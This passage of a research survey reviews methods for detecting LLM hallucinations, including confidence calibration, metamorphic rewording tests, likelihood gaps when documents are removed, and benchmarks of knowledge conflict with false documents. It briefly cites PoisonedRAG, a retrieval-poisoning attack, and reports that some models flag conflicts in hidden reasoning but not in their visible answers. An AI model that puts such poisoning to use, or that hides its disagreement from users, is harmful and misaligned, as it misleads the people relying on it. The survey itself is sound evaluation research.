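DINCO is weaker in this setting. On SimpleQA, its AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.605 with GPT-4.1, well below that of self-consistency alone, and from 0.762 to 0.697 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stated percentages can be very crude. When asked how many years a Tunisian mufti served, GPT-4.1 answered two, although the right answer is three. Over separate prompts, it stated 100% confidence in eight of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and 80% in the other two. Dividing by the total of all ten percentages lowers its confidence in "two" to a sensible 10%.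 But if a model responds this way to most hard questions, the results can do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Stated percentages can work better than this. On TriviaQA, where the distractors still came from beam search, DINCO reached an AUC of 0.857 using Qwen3-8B's percentages, close to the 0.879 it reached using probabilities. The difference in results between the two datasets could come from the distractors, the models or the difficulty of the questions.

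*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation in a model's stated confidence to a small group of internal components that do not respond to whether the answer is correct. In the conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), changes in stated confidence came mainly from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and mostly reflected how far the conversation had progressed. The probability of "True" was more informative. It generally ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, barely moved when the tester repeated the question, and changed mainly when the tester proposed a contradictory answer.

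*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses such contradictions directly. The method adds a distractor to the original question, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. If the model's answer changes or its confidence shifts, the method lowers the confidence in the original answer. Across seven classification benchmarks, this reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 23% to 7%.

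But CaliDist needs a fixed list of possible answers to build its distractors, and Jawad and Caragea used 200 labelled examples per task to set its scale. Much of its benefit also depends on token probabilities. When GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash output their confidence as percentages instead, the average ECE changed by less than one percentage point and sometimes increased.

### Rewordings and negations

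Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, do without numerical confidence. A metamorphic relation is an idea from software testing: if a tester changes a program's input in a certain way, the output should change, or stay the same, in a predictable way. The tester can then find errors without knowing the right output. Their detector, MetaQA, has four steps:

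1. The model answers the question in a short sentence.
2. It writes several rewordings that keep the meaning of the answer and several negations that reverse it.
3. It judges separately whether each new sentence is true, with "Yes", "No" or "Not sure".
4. A "No" to a rewording or a "Yes" to a negation scores 1, the opposite responses score 0, and "Not sure" scores 0.5. MetaQA flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

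This scoring accounts for whether each version agrees with or contradicts the original claim, so MetaQA can handle a false claim that the model rejects. If the model answers "No" to "The Berlin Wall came down in 1988" and "Yes" to "The Berlin Wall did not fall in 1988", both responses count against the original claim.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model repeated the myth that humans use about 10% of their brains. Resampling the answer mostly produced the same myth, so SelfCheckGPT, a detector that measures disagreement between samples, gave it a hallucination score of only 0.2. MetaQA gave it 0.75 because the model rejected rewordings of its answer and accepted most of the negations. One supposed negation, "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", meant the same as the original. The model rejected it, and MetaQA wrongly counted this in the original answer's favour.

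Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on 1,582 questions, including all 817 from TruthfulQA, after updating the reference answers to 238 of them. Across four models, MetaQA's average F1 was between 0.154 and 0.368 higher than SelfCheckGPT's. With GPT-4o, MetaQA scored 0.584 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.403. MetaQA used about 15 times as many tokens as answering the question once, slightly fewer than SelfCheckGPT.

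MetaQA still missed more than half of GPT-4o's hallucinations on TruthfulQA, with a recall of 0.459. Feng's recall on questions from the same benchmark was much higher, at 0.80, but MetaQA was tested on the harder and more realistic task of catching errors in the model's own answers.

### Firm false beliefs

None of these methods can catch a firm false belief, such as the model's belief that the Berlin Wall fell in 1988. That model's sensitivity is 0.90, whether or not the sign is kept. Its total confidence is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, so DINCO's division leaves the 0.95 unchanged. It would accept MetaQA's rewordings and reject the negations, so its hallucination score would be 0. Wang and Stengel-Eskin recognise this limit, noting that if a model's errors came from confident misconceptions, its total confidence would be similar for right and wrong answers.

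Training models to follow instructions seems to make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. These made up 5% to 16% of all their wrong answers. In 68.4% of cases, repeated sampling produced the same false answer, so checking for agreement between samples would not expose it.

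A model can generate one answer with near certainty and still rate another higher when asked to judge them, so a high probability doesn't necessarily indicate a firm false belief. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of hallucinations about facts the models otherwise knew occurred with high certainty. Altered claims have a better chance of exposing these errors because the model's parameters already encode the right answer.

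Errors are hardest to catch when the model repeats them however the question is worded. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in at least ten phrasings. About 36% of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every phrasing, with no sign of doubt. When the prompts also included a version that allowed "I don't know", the figure fell to 4%, because the models expressed uncertainty on most of the other questions.

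Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of these remaining errors and 36% of the errors that some rewording corrected. The seven did not include Feng's detector, DINCO or MetaQA, so this is only indirect evidence about altered claims. For errors caused by wrong parametric knowledge, *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) recommends combining detection with retrieval or direct edits to what the model has learned.

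## Does an answer lose support when its evidence is removed?

When a model answers from documents, a tester can delete the documents and measure how much less likely each sentence of the answer becomes. The likelihood should fall for a sentence that came from the documents and change little for one the model invented.

### The likelihood gap

The test starts with a finished answer. A scoring model, which need not be the model that wrote the answer, assigns a probability to each of the answer's tokens, given the preceding ones, once with the documents and once without them. Because the text is the same both times, chance differences in wording can't affect the comparison.

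The likelihood gap is the average difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

gap = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(token, with documents) − log p(token, without documents)]

Both probabilities also take into account the question and the earlier tokens of the answer.

Suppose the shop's policy allows 30 days and the chatbot writes "You have 30 days." The probabilities in the table are invented. Each word counts as one token, and the logarithms are natural.

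| Token | Probability with the policy | Probability without it | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| have | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| days | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 1.47, so the gap is 1.47 ÷ 4, or about 0.37. Most of it comes from the number.

If the chatbot adds "Bring your receipt" and the policy doesn't mention receipts, the two sets of probabilities should be similar, so the gap should be close to 0. "You have 60 days" should have a negative gap, because the policy makes 60 less likely. A detector that flags low gaps can therefore catch both invented details and contradictions.

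### Removing one passage at a time

To find which passage a sentence depends on, the tester deletes passages one at a time, because deleting them all together doesn't distinguish between them. In this method, called leave-one-out removal, the tester scores the answer after each deletion and puts the passage back before deleting the next. The candidate source for a sentence is the passage whose removal lowers the sentence's average log-probability the most.

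For example, a shop's help page might have passages on returns, delivery and opening hours. If removing the returns passage lowers the average log-probability of "You have 30 days" by 0.35, and removing either of the other passages lowers it by 0.02 or less, the returns passage is the one to check.

Each passage requires another run of the scoring model, so the method takes a lot of compute for long documents. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes several shortcuts, such as scoring with a smaller model, that are faster but somewhat less accurate.

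### How the method developed

Researchers first used this comparison to rate whole summaries and answers. In *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced a score for summaries called CoCo. It is the average fall in the probability of a summary's important words, such as nouns and verbs, when the relevant parts of the article are masked. They masked only those parts because they were concerned that a summarisation model with no article to read might give every token a probability near zero. One summary called the golfer Tiger Woods "the American", although the article did not give his nationality. Masking lowered the probability of "American" by only 0.03, compared with 0.41 for "Augusta" and 0.63 for "Monday", which were both in the article. CoCo thus correctly gave "American" a low score, because the word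 was true but unsupported by the article. CoCo's correlation with human ratings was 0.59 on one set of news summaries, against 0.49 for the best earlier measure, but only 0.24 on another set.

Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, applied the idea to conversations about a document. Their score is the log of the ratio between the response's probability with the document and its probability without it, which equals the sum, rather than the average, of the token differences in the table above. They kept the earlier conversation in both cases because a reply such as "Yes, until Friday" means little on its own. On BEGIN, a benchmark of 11,059 responses, the score reached an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.861 when the conversation was left out.

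Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, looked for the sentences in a document that led the model to make a statement. Their method removes random sets of sentences, records how the statement's probability changes, and fits a linear model that predicts the probability based on which sentences remain. Each sentence's weight in that linear model is its score. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. They also distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. In the broken-radio example, the policy's line about clothing caused the answer but didn't support it.

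Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, scored answers with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Words such as "the" are predictable with or without a document, so ConSens ignores them, along with words already in the question. For the remaining words, it calculates the perplexity, which here is the average of 1 divided by each word's probability. If R is the perplexity without the document divided by the perplexity with it, then

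ConSens = (R − 1) ÷ (R + 1)

The score lies between −1 and 1. In one example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. A passage about a scientist named David Baker who designs proteins cuts the average perplexity from about 3,978 to 186, so R is about 21 and the score is 0.91. A passage about a footballer named David Baker makes the answer less likely than it is with no passage, and the score is −0.94.

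ConSens reached an AUC of 0.92 in distinguishing answers that ChatGPT wrote with a Wikipedia extract from those it wrote without one. In another experiment, Vankov and colleagues gave the scoring model three documents with each answer and removed one document at a time. In 89% of cases, the score was lowest when they removed the document that the question was about. These results show that the score responds to missing evidence, but neither experiment used human labels of hallucinations, so how well it finds false sentences remains untested here.

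### Scoring each sentence

An answer can score high overall even if one of its ten sentences is invented and the other nine are supported. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, therefore calculated the likelihood gap for each sentence. The detector needs a cut-off for the gap but no training.

Bouke tested it on three benchmarks. The main one, RAGTruth, contains summaries, descriptions of structured data, and answers to questions, with hallucinated text marked by people. Bouke's sample had 4,191 sentences, of which 534 were hallucinated. Six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored the answers, none of which they had written. The AUC ranged from 0.717 to 0.745, so even the smallest models did nearly as well as the largest. Ordinary perplexity with the documents present, which measures only how surprising the text is,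 had an AUC of 0.597 to 0.666.

The table compares how well each sentence's gap and the whole answer's gap rank individual sentences. Both gaps come from the largest scoring model.

| Benchmark | Material | AUC, sentence gap | AUC, whole-answer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summaries, descriptions of data, answers | 0.745 | 0.690 |
| TofuEval | Summaries of meetings | 0.700 | 0.668 |
| RAGBench | Short answers in six fields | 0.603 | 0.535 |

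Some of this advantage is built in, since a single score for the whole answer can't rank the sentences within it. A fairer test is how well each score identifies answers that contain a hallucination. On RAGTruth, the lowest sentence gap in an answer reached an AUC of 0.814, against 0.736 for the answer's average gap. The improvement was also significant on TofuEval, but not on RAGBench or with the smaller scoring models on RAGTruth.

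Bouke also divided each context into five passages and removed them one at a time. A classifier that used these results along with the gap, perplexity and sentence length raised the AUC on RAGTruth only from 0.745 to 0.773. It detected invented details and contradictions about equally well, with AUCs of 0.770 and 0.777. Two of its inputs measured how much the scoring model's predictions changed, but not whether the actual sentence became more or less likely. Alone, they reached AUCs of only 0.65 and 0.61, which suggests that the direction of the change matters, as it does for Feng's altered claims.

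Leave-one-out removal was most useful for finding a candidate source for each sentence. Three annotators checked the passages it returned for 120 supported sentences and judged that 58% fully supported the sentence and 82.5% at least partly supported it. On a separate sample of 556 supported sentences, a language model rated 88.1% of the returned passages as at least partly supporting the sentence, compared with 16.4% of randomly chosen passages. The method also returns passages for invented sentences, which neither check covered, so a reviewer still has to read the passage to see whether it supports the sentence.

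An AUC of about 0.74 is useful for deciding which sentences to review first, but too low for deleting sentences automatically. The strongest separate verifiers were more accurate on the same sentences.

### Comparing internal states

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares the scoring model's internal states with and without the documents. At each token of the answer, the model's last layer produces a long list of numbers. CORTEX subtracts the list produced without the documents from the list produced with them. A small classifier, trained on answers with labelled hallucinations, turns the difference into a hallucination score.

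Evidence can also reach a token through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose a customer who bought a coat on 1 March reads "You have 30 days, so you can return it until 31 March." If the tester removes the policy, the scoring model can still infer 31 March from "30 days" earlier in the answer. Removing the policy therefore barely affects the date, even though the policy supports it. To account for this, CORTEX gives the classifier a second measure, which subtracts the changes at the earlier answer tokens the model is using. It also smooths the scores, because hallucinated tokens usually come in runs.

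With three different scoring models, CORTEX reached token-level AUCs of 0.924 to 0.937 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. On HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, it reached 0.823 to 0.843. Because few tokens are hallucinated, a detector can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. Average precision, which reflects the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated across a range of cut-offs, was only 0.55 to 0.59 on RAGTruth.

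It isn't clear how much of this performance comes from comparing two runs. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, the difference in internal states alone reached an AUC of 0.907 on RAGTruth, about the same as the 0.908 reached by RAGLens, a detector that uses only the run with the documents. Adding the second measure and the smoothing raised CORTEX's AUC to 0.937, but smoothing would also work with other token-level detectors. Unlike the likelihood gap, CORTEX also needs thousands of labelled answers for training.

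### Substituting random documents

Removing the documents shortens the input and leaves the question without source material. To avoid this, *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) replaces them with documents from another question. It then compares the scoring model's predictions for each next token with the original and substituted documents. Its measure counts a shift between words of similar meaning as smaller than one between unrelated words.

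LUMINA combines this score with a second, which measures how late in the model's layers its final prediction forms. Yeh and colleagues interpret late changes as a sign that the model is adding knowledge stored in its parameters. The hallucination score is half the second score minus half the first, so it is highest when the documents matter little and the prediction forms late.

For whole answers, LUMINA reached AUCs of 0.745 to 0.857 on RAGTruth, with answers from four models, and 0.915 to 0.990 on HalluRAG, with answers from three. The HalluRAG figures are imprecise. The published recall and precision imply that the model with the 0.990 AUC produced only about 10 hallucinations in the test set. These results can't be ranked against Bouke's or CORTEX's, because LUMINA scores answers, Bouke's method scores sentences and CORTEX scores tokens.

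Yeh and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the causes of 50 of the hallucinations that LUMINA missed. In 64% of these cases, GPT-5 judged that a summary had received a low hallucination score because most of its content came from the documents. Bouke scored each sentence separately because of this same problem.

### When the evidence appears twice

Suppose the 30-day period is in both the returns passage and the footer. If the tester removes only one, the other still supplies the answer, so leave-one-out removal can make both seem irrelevant. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) describes this problem for duplicated sentences in RAG systems and instead uses the Shapley value, which averages a sentence's effect over many combinations of the other sentences. In the simplest case, where either copy alone is enough to produce the answer, each gets half the credit.

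Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are in long documents with charts and tables. A typical copy is a sentence that restates a value from a chart. In one benchmark, for about a fifth of the questions they could assess, a necessary fact also appeared outside the location listed as the evidence. This was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports.

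Yuan and colleagues then tested four models on six-page inputs that included a copy. Three models read the pages as images and one read the text. When they masked the listed evidence, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they masked every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, masking one location would have made the answer wrongly appear not to depend on the fact. These figures come from only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the inputs were chosen so that the problem could occur. On these inputs, ContextCite split the credit among the copies, so the listed passage received about a third of its normal score, while all the copies together received about the normal amount.

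A tester can reduce the problem by finding the copies of a fact and masking them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for passages that established the same fact. Masking the passages it found lowered the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models. But when two passages contain the same fact, masking either or both still can't show which one the model used.

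The likelihood gap doesn't have this weakness, because it removes all the documents at once. It also works better for a sentence that draws on several passages, where removing any one of them may have only a small effect.

### When the model already knows the answer

A supported sentence can have a small gap if the scoring model can predict it from memory. In the shop example, the scoring model gave "30" a probability of 0.30 without the policy, and the gap was 0.37. If that probability had been 0.90, the gap would have been 0.09. If the shop allowed 45 days, and the scoring model gave "45" a probability of 0.02 without the policy and 0.95 with it, the gap would be 1.04. The policy supports all three sentences equally well, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.2 would flag only the one with the most predictable number.

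Many of the questions in RAGBench are factual ones that a model can answer without the documents. Bouke thinks this is why the detector's AUC there was only 0.603. The score may also be low because Bouke cut each context to 1,800 tokens, which removed some text from about a quarter of the RAGBench cases, and because most of the sample came from a single medical dataset. The question-and-answer format is evidently not the problem, because the version with a classifier reached 0.800 on the questions in RAGTruth.

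The closed-book filter would remove the questions that cause this problem from a test set, but a deployed detector must handle whatever users ask. It will raise false alarms on well-known facts, and clearing them requires a second check that compares the sentence with the documents.

### When an invented sentence fits the topic

An invented sentence can also have a large gap because the documents make words about its topic more likely. Suppose the chatbot adds "Refunds take five working days", which is not in the policy. A text about returns might raise the probability of "refunds" from 0.01 to 0.10. The difference in logarithms is 2.30, twice what the number contributed in the original example. If the probabilities of the other four words don't change, the sentence's gap is 2.30 ÷ 5 = 0.46, which is higher than the 0.37 for the supported sentence.

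An experiment by Vankov and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. For 657 questions about medical abstracts, they removed the two sentences each question was based on. The average ConSens score fell from 0.95 to 0.27, not to zero, and scores varied widely. The rest of each abstract was still on the same topic, which probably made the answer's vocabulary more likely, and in some cases it may have contained other evidence.

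Substituting a random document removes the topic along with the evidence, so it can't show which of them supported the sentence. A better control is a passage on the same topic that lacks the answer, like the false passages in *InfoMem*. If the model gives the sentence the same probability with either passage, the original probably contributed only the topic.

### The scoring model may not behave like the writing model

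These methods measure how much the documents help the scoring model predict the text. The model that wrote the answer may have relied on them much more or much less. For instance, a large model might recall an obscure drug dose from training and ignore a document that contains it. A small scoring model that never learned the dose will predict it much better with the document than without it, so the gap will be large. That gap correctly suggests that the document supports the dose, but wrongly suggests that the large model got the dose from the document.

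A scoring model with little factual knowledge can be an advantage when checking whether evidence supports an answer. Vankov and colleagues chose a small model partly because of evidence that small models follow the context more closely. When they replaced it with a 70-billion-parameter model, the AUC in their three-document experiment fell from 0.88 to 0.82. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B detected hallucinations in the newer Llama 3 8B's answers at least about as well as Llama 3 8B did.

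This lets a tester check answers from commercial models whose probabilities are not available. But to find out whether the model that wrote the answer used a document, the tester has to change the document and run that model again.

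## Does the answer follow when the evidence is changed?

Replacing evidence tests whether the answer changes to match the new evidence, while removing it tests only whether the answer changes. Suppose a shop's policy allows returns within 30 days. If a tester deletes the return period, a chatbot that used the policy should stop answering 30 days, but a chatbot that switches to 14 days for no good reason would also pass this test. If the tester changes 30 to 45 instead, the only correct answer is 45 days.

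Replacing the evidence also works when the model could have answered from memory. In that case, removing the policy can make it look irrelevant because the chatbot still answers 30, but the same chatbot may well answer 45 if the number in the policy is changed to 45.

The drawback is that the new evidence can contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the document, or read it and rejected it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two other kinds of knowledge conflict: documents can contradict each other, and a model can give different answers from its own knowledge when a question is reworded.

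### Follow, keep or neither

After a fact in a document is changed, a model's response can follow the document, keep the old answer, or do neither. Suppose a tester changes one fact in each of 100 documents and asks a model about each changed fact. The model gives the new answer 78 times and the old one 13 times, so the follow rate is 78% and the keep rate is 13%. Of the other 9 responses, which count as neither, 5 decline to answer, 3 give a third answer, and 1 gives both the old and new answers without choosing.

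Some researchers leave out the cases where the model neither follows the changed document nor keeps its old answer, which raises the follow rate to 78 ÷ (78 + 13), or 86%. A model that follows the document 48 times, keeps its old answer 8 times and does neither 44 times would also get 86%, although it followed fewer than half of the documents.

The third group can contain most of the errors. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, and every model did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these questions were the original fact. A test that checked only for the original answer would have missed nearly all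 of these errors.

Models give the old answer more often when the edit keeps the familiar subject. When Zhong and colleagues contradicted well-known facts, for example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave the old answer more than three times as often as it gave neither the old answer nor the new one. Tighidet and colleagues' fully invented documents contained little that could prompt recall of the original fact. When they replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards half, then partly recovered at higher shares.

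### Results for recent models

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works. Each question came with one sentence that stated a different answer, such as the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often the models followed that sentence in three situations. In the second, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the user introduced the sentence as a new source. In the third, the prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. This third test used only 100 questions.

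| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document in essentially every case. How often a model follows a document therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so two studies that word their prompts differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

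The models were also more likely to keep their own answers about famous subjects. Once GPT-5.5 had given its own answer, it followed the document on 95% of questions about the most obscure third of subjects and 71% of those about the best-known third. DeepSeek V3's 53% partly reflects responses that gave neither answer, which made up 25.5% of its responses in that situation.

The near-perfect rates in the first column are less alarming than they look, because the models often didn't know the correct answer to begin with. Without a document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. Llama 4 Maverick also had good reason to reject some of the sentences, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

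Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether a false article could make models give up answers they knew. They used only multiple-choice exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article, with references, supporting a wrong answer. When given the article, the models chose its answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the right answer more often than the other three.

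### How these tests developed

*Memory vs. Context?* credits Longpre and colleagues (2021) with formalising the conflict between a document and a model's memory. Their method, entity substitution, replaces the name that answers a question with another. According to Jeripity Venkata, their seven models kept the old answer about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024) used fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models followed the document about 96% of the time.

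Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the documents, because swapping one name leaves a passage whose other details still fit the original name. This is plausible, but the experiment with one-sentence documents didn't test it, and the two earlier studies also used different models.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *RECALL*, tested whether models could still answer correctly when given false documents. They had ChatGPT alter passages about historical events and scientific terms, then asked models to choose between the true answer and the false one. On the historical questions, Llama 2 13B was right 97% of the time with the original passage, 62% with no passage and 13% with the altered one. When the alterations didn't affect the answer, it was right 94% of the time.

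Their main measure of robustness is the misleading rate, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong with the altered passage, out of those it answers correctly with no passage. For Llama 2 13B on the historical questions, it was 85%. But this probably overstates how often the passage overrode real knowledge, because some of the original correct answers may have been guesses. With two options, a model that knew 24% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 24 + 76 ÷ 2 = 62% right, including 38% by luck.

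Two benchmarks, ClashEval and FaithEval, followed in 2024. Kim and colleagues cite ClashEval for the finding that models often give up correct knowledge to agree with a retrieved document. FaithEval includes science questions with passages that support a false answer. Its answer key lists that false answer, whereas *RECALL*'s lists the true one, so the same response can pass one benchmark and fail the other.

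Luo and colleagues tested their five models on at most 25 questions from FaithEval. It was the only question set on which the models mostly kept their own answers, which counts as unfaithful under FaithEval's scoring. Luo and colleagues suggest that FaithEval's claims are too obviously false to be convincing.

### Metamorphic testing of RAG systems

All of these tests need a known right answer, which is hard to supply for a chatbot whose documents change every week. Metamorphic testing, the idea behind the MetaQA detector, instead checks whether two outputs are related as expected. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. It should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. If the labels differ, the program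 has made a mistake. But if it labels both sentences negative, it passes the test even though both labels are wrong.

Whether a RAG system's answer should change depends on which part of the evidence is edited. An answer about returns should change if the return period changes, but not if the telephone number does.

Kim and colleagues tested a RAG system built on GPT-5-mini in this way. They made eight of their eleven alterations both before and after retrieval. Before retrieval, they changed the stored documents and reran the whole system, much as would happen in a real update. After retrieval, they changed only the text that the search had already fetched, so any new failure had to come from the model rather than the search. The other three alterations, such as fetching more chunks, are possible only before retrieval, so each question had 8 × 2 + 3 = 19 altered cases. They used 300 questions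 that had passed the closed-book filter from each of five datasets, which gave 28,500 altered cases in total.

The system violated the expected relation in 1,925 cases, or 6.8%. Average violation rates ranged from 4.9% to 10.2%, depending on the dataset and stage. The table shows the range across the five datasets for three of the alterations.

| Alteration | Before retrieval | After retrieval |
|---|---|---|
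| Injected contradiction | 11.5–27.6% | 18.0–27.0% |
| Splitting chunks in two | 5.0–14.7% | 2.0–9.0% |
| Typing errors | 2.3–9.0% | 1.9–9.7% |

Testing at both stages was worthwhile because the two stages mostly exposed different failures. On the four financial datasets, only 12% to 18% of the failures found at either stage appeared at both. The overlap was 45% on RepLiQA, the set of fictional documents, where each question concerns one short document and the search tends to fetch similar text either way.

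#### How the test decides what counts as a failure

GPT-5-mini also checks the edits and, for RepLiQA, judges whether two answers mean the same thing. The financial answers are numbers, which a program compares directly. When Kim and colleagues repeated 100 of the final RepLiQA judgements five times each, GPT-5-mini gave the same verdict all five times in 94 of them.

Under a fixed rule, a response that declines to answer fails if the evidence is intact and passes if the edit changed the evidence's meaning. This is sensible when the edit removed evidence but lenient when it replaced evidence, because a chatbot that always answered "I don't know" would pass every replacement test. The violation rates therefore leave out some failures to follow the documents.

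The rates for injected contradictions are the hardest to interpret, because the original statement may remain alongside the false one. When asked what a yoga studio had launched in early 2024, the system gave its original answer despite an injected contradiction, and Kim and colleagues counted this as a failure. In another case, its answer followed an injected claim that an app couldn't convert currencies, and they counted that as a failure too, because the answer contradicted the true one. They describe both edits as changing the meaning, so by their own rule the second response should have passed.

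#### Comparison with RAGAS

Kim and colleagues also compared their verdicts with the known answers. Their fault detection reached an F1 of 0.927 on RepLiQA and 1.000 on the four financial datasets. They ran the same cases through four metrics from RAGAS, a toolkit that rates individual RAG answers, and the best result was 0.570.

The perfect scores follow from the design, because the closed-book filter ensured that every original answer was correct. Checking a new number against the original answer is therefore the same as checking it against the answer key. The RepLiQA result is more informative, though it benefits from the same filter. The comparison also puts RAGAS at a disadvantage, because its metrics measure things like whether the retrieved text supports an answer. If the retrieved text contains a false statement and the model repeats it accurately, the answer should get a high score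 for support. Comparing two runs is useful here because it can reveal a change that neither answer shows alone.

### MetaRAG

Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025), in *MetaRAG*, adapt MetaQA to answers that come with retrieved text. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single facts.
2. A model writes several rewordings and several negations of each fact.
3. A verifier reads the retrieved text and judges whether it supports each version, with "Yes", "No" or "Not sure".
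4. MetaRAG scores these judgements from 0 to 1, as MetaQA does. Each fact gets its average score, and the whole answer gets the score of its worst fact.

Using the worst fact avoids the problem that LUMINA had with summaries, where supported sentences hid an invented one.

Suppose the policy allows 30 days and the chatbot answers "You have 60 days. Bring your receipt." The verifier should reject every rewording of the first sentence and accept every negation, giving it a score of 1. If the policy doesn't mention receipts, the verifier should neither accept nor reject any version of the second sentence, giving it a score of 0.5, which is the cut-off used in the experiments. Sok and colleagues say in one place that MetaRAG flags scores above the cut-off and in another that it flags scores at or above it. This difference could decide whether MetaRAG catches an answer whose only fault is an invented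 detail.

The test used 67 chatbot answers about 23 internal company documents. Annotators had marked 31 of the answers as hallucinated. The best of the 26 configurations tested caught all 31 and raised 4 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.939. Over five further runs, its F1 averaged 0.911, while another configuration averaged 0.940.

These results are good, but the test was very small. Sok and colleagues chose the best configurations using the same 67 answers, some of which they had edited to balance the two classes. They didn't compare MetaRAG with other detectors, or with asking the verifier about each original fact, so it isn't clear how much the rewordings and negations help.

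MetaRAG also never reruns the chatbot, so it tests whether the documents support an answer, not whether the answer depends on them.

### What should a model do with a false document?

A replacement test needs a rule for which response counts as correct, and researchers disagree about that rule when the model has good reason to think the document is false. Some want the model to follow the document, some want it to reject the document's claim, and others want it to report the conflict.

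#### The case for following it

In many products, the documents are the best authority available. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer differs between plans and changes over time, so the model's memory is unreliable. If the documents are treated as the only authority, a reviewer can also check every claim by reading them.

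Models can also resist a document most strongly where their memory is least reliable. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the best predictor of this resistance is whether the fact changes over time or is open to dispute. A model that keeps its answer despite a new document about a changeable fact may be relying on outdated information.

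Under this rule, only the new answer passes, as in FaithEval.

#### The case for resisting it

Liu and colleagues argue that users should get correct answers even when the retrieved text is wrong. Some text on the open web is mistaken, and some is malicious. Kim and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded 90% of the time after planting as few as five texts per targeted question in a collection of millions. A model that always follows its documents has no defence against such a text once the search retrieves it.

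A model can't reliably resist altered evidence unless its own knowledge is reliable. If the five models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment had always kept the answers they gave without a document, they would have been wrong on 38% to 60% of the questions.

A resistance score should therefore count only questions that the model answers correctly without the document, as the misleading rate does. The closed-book filter removes these questions.

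#### The case for reporting the conflict

Luo and colleagues argue that the model should tell the user when it disagrees with the document, because the user may not know that the document is wrong. Reporting the disagreement also helps when the model is wrong, since the user can check both answers.

Current models often don't mention the conflict. In the multiple-choice test, only about a third of responses did. Most of the others gave the document's answer without comment. Some responses mentioned the conflict but still gave the false answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models mentioned conflicts considerably more often in their reasoning than in the answer, where the user would see them.

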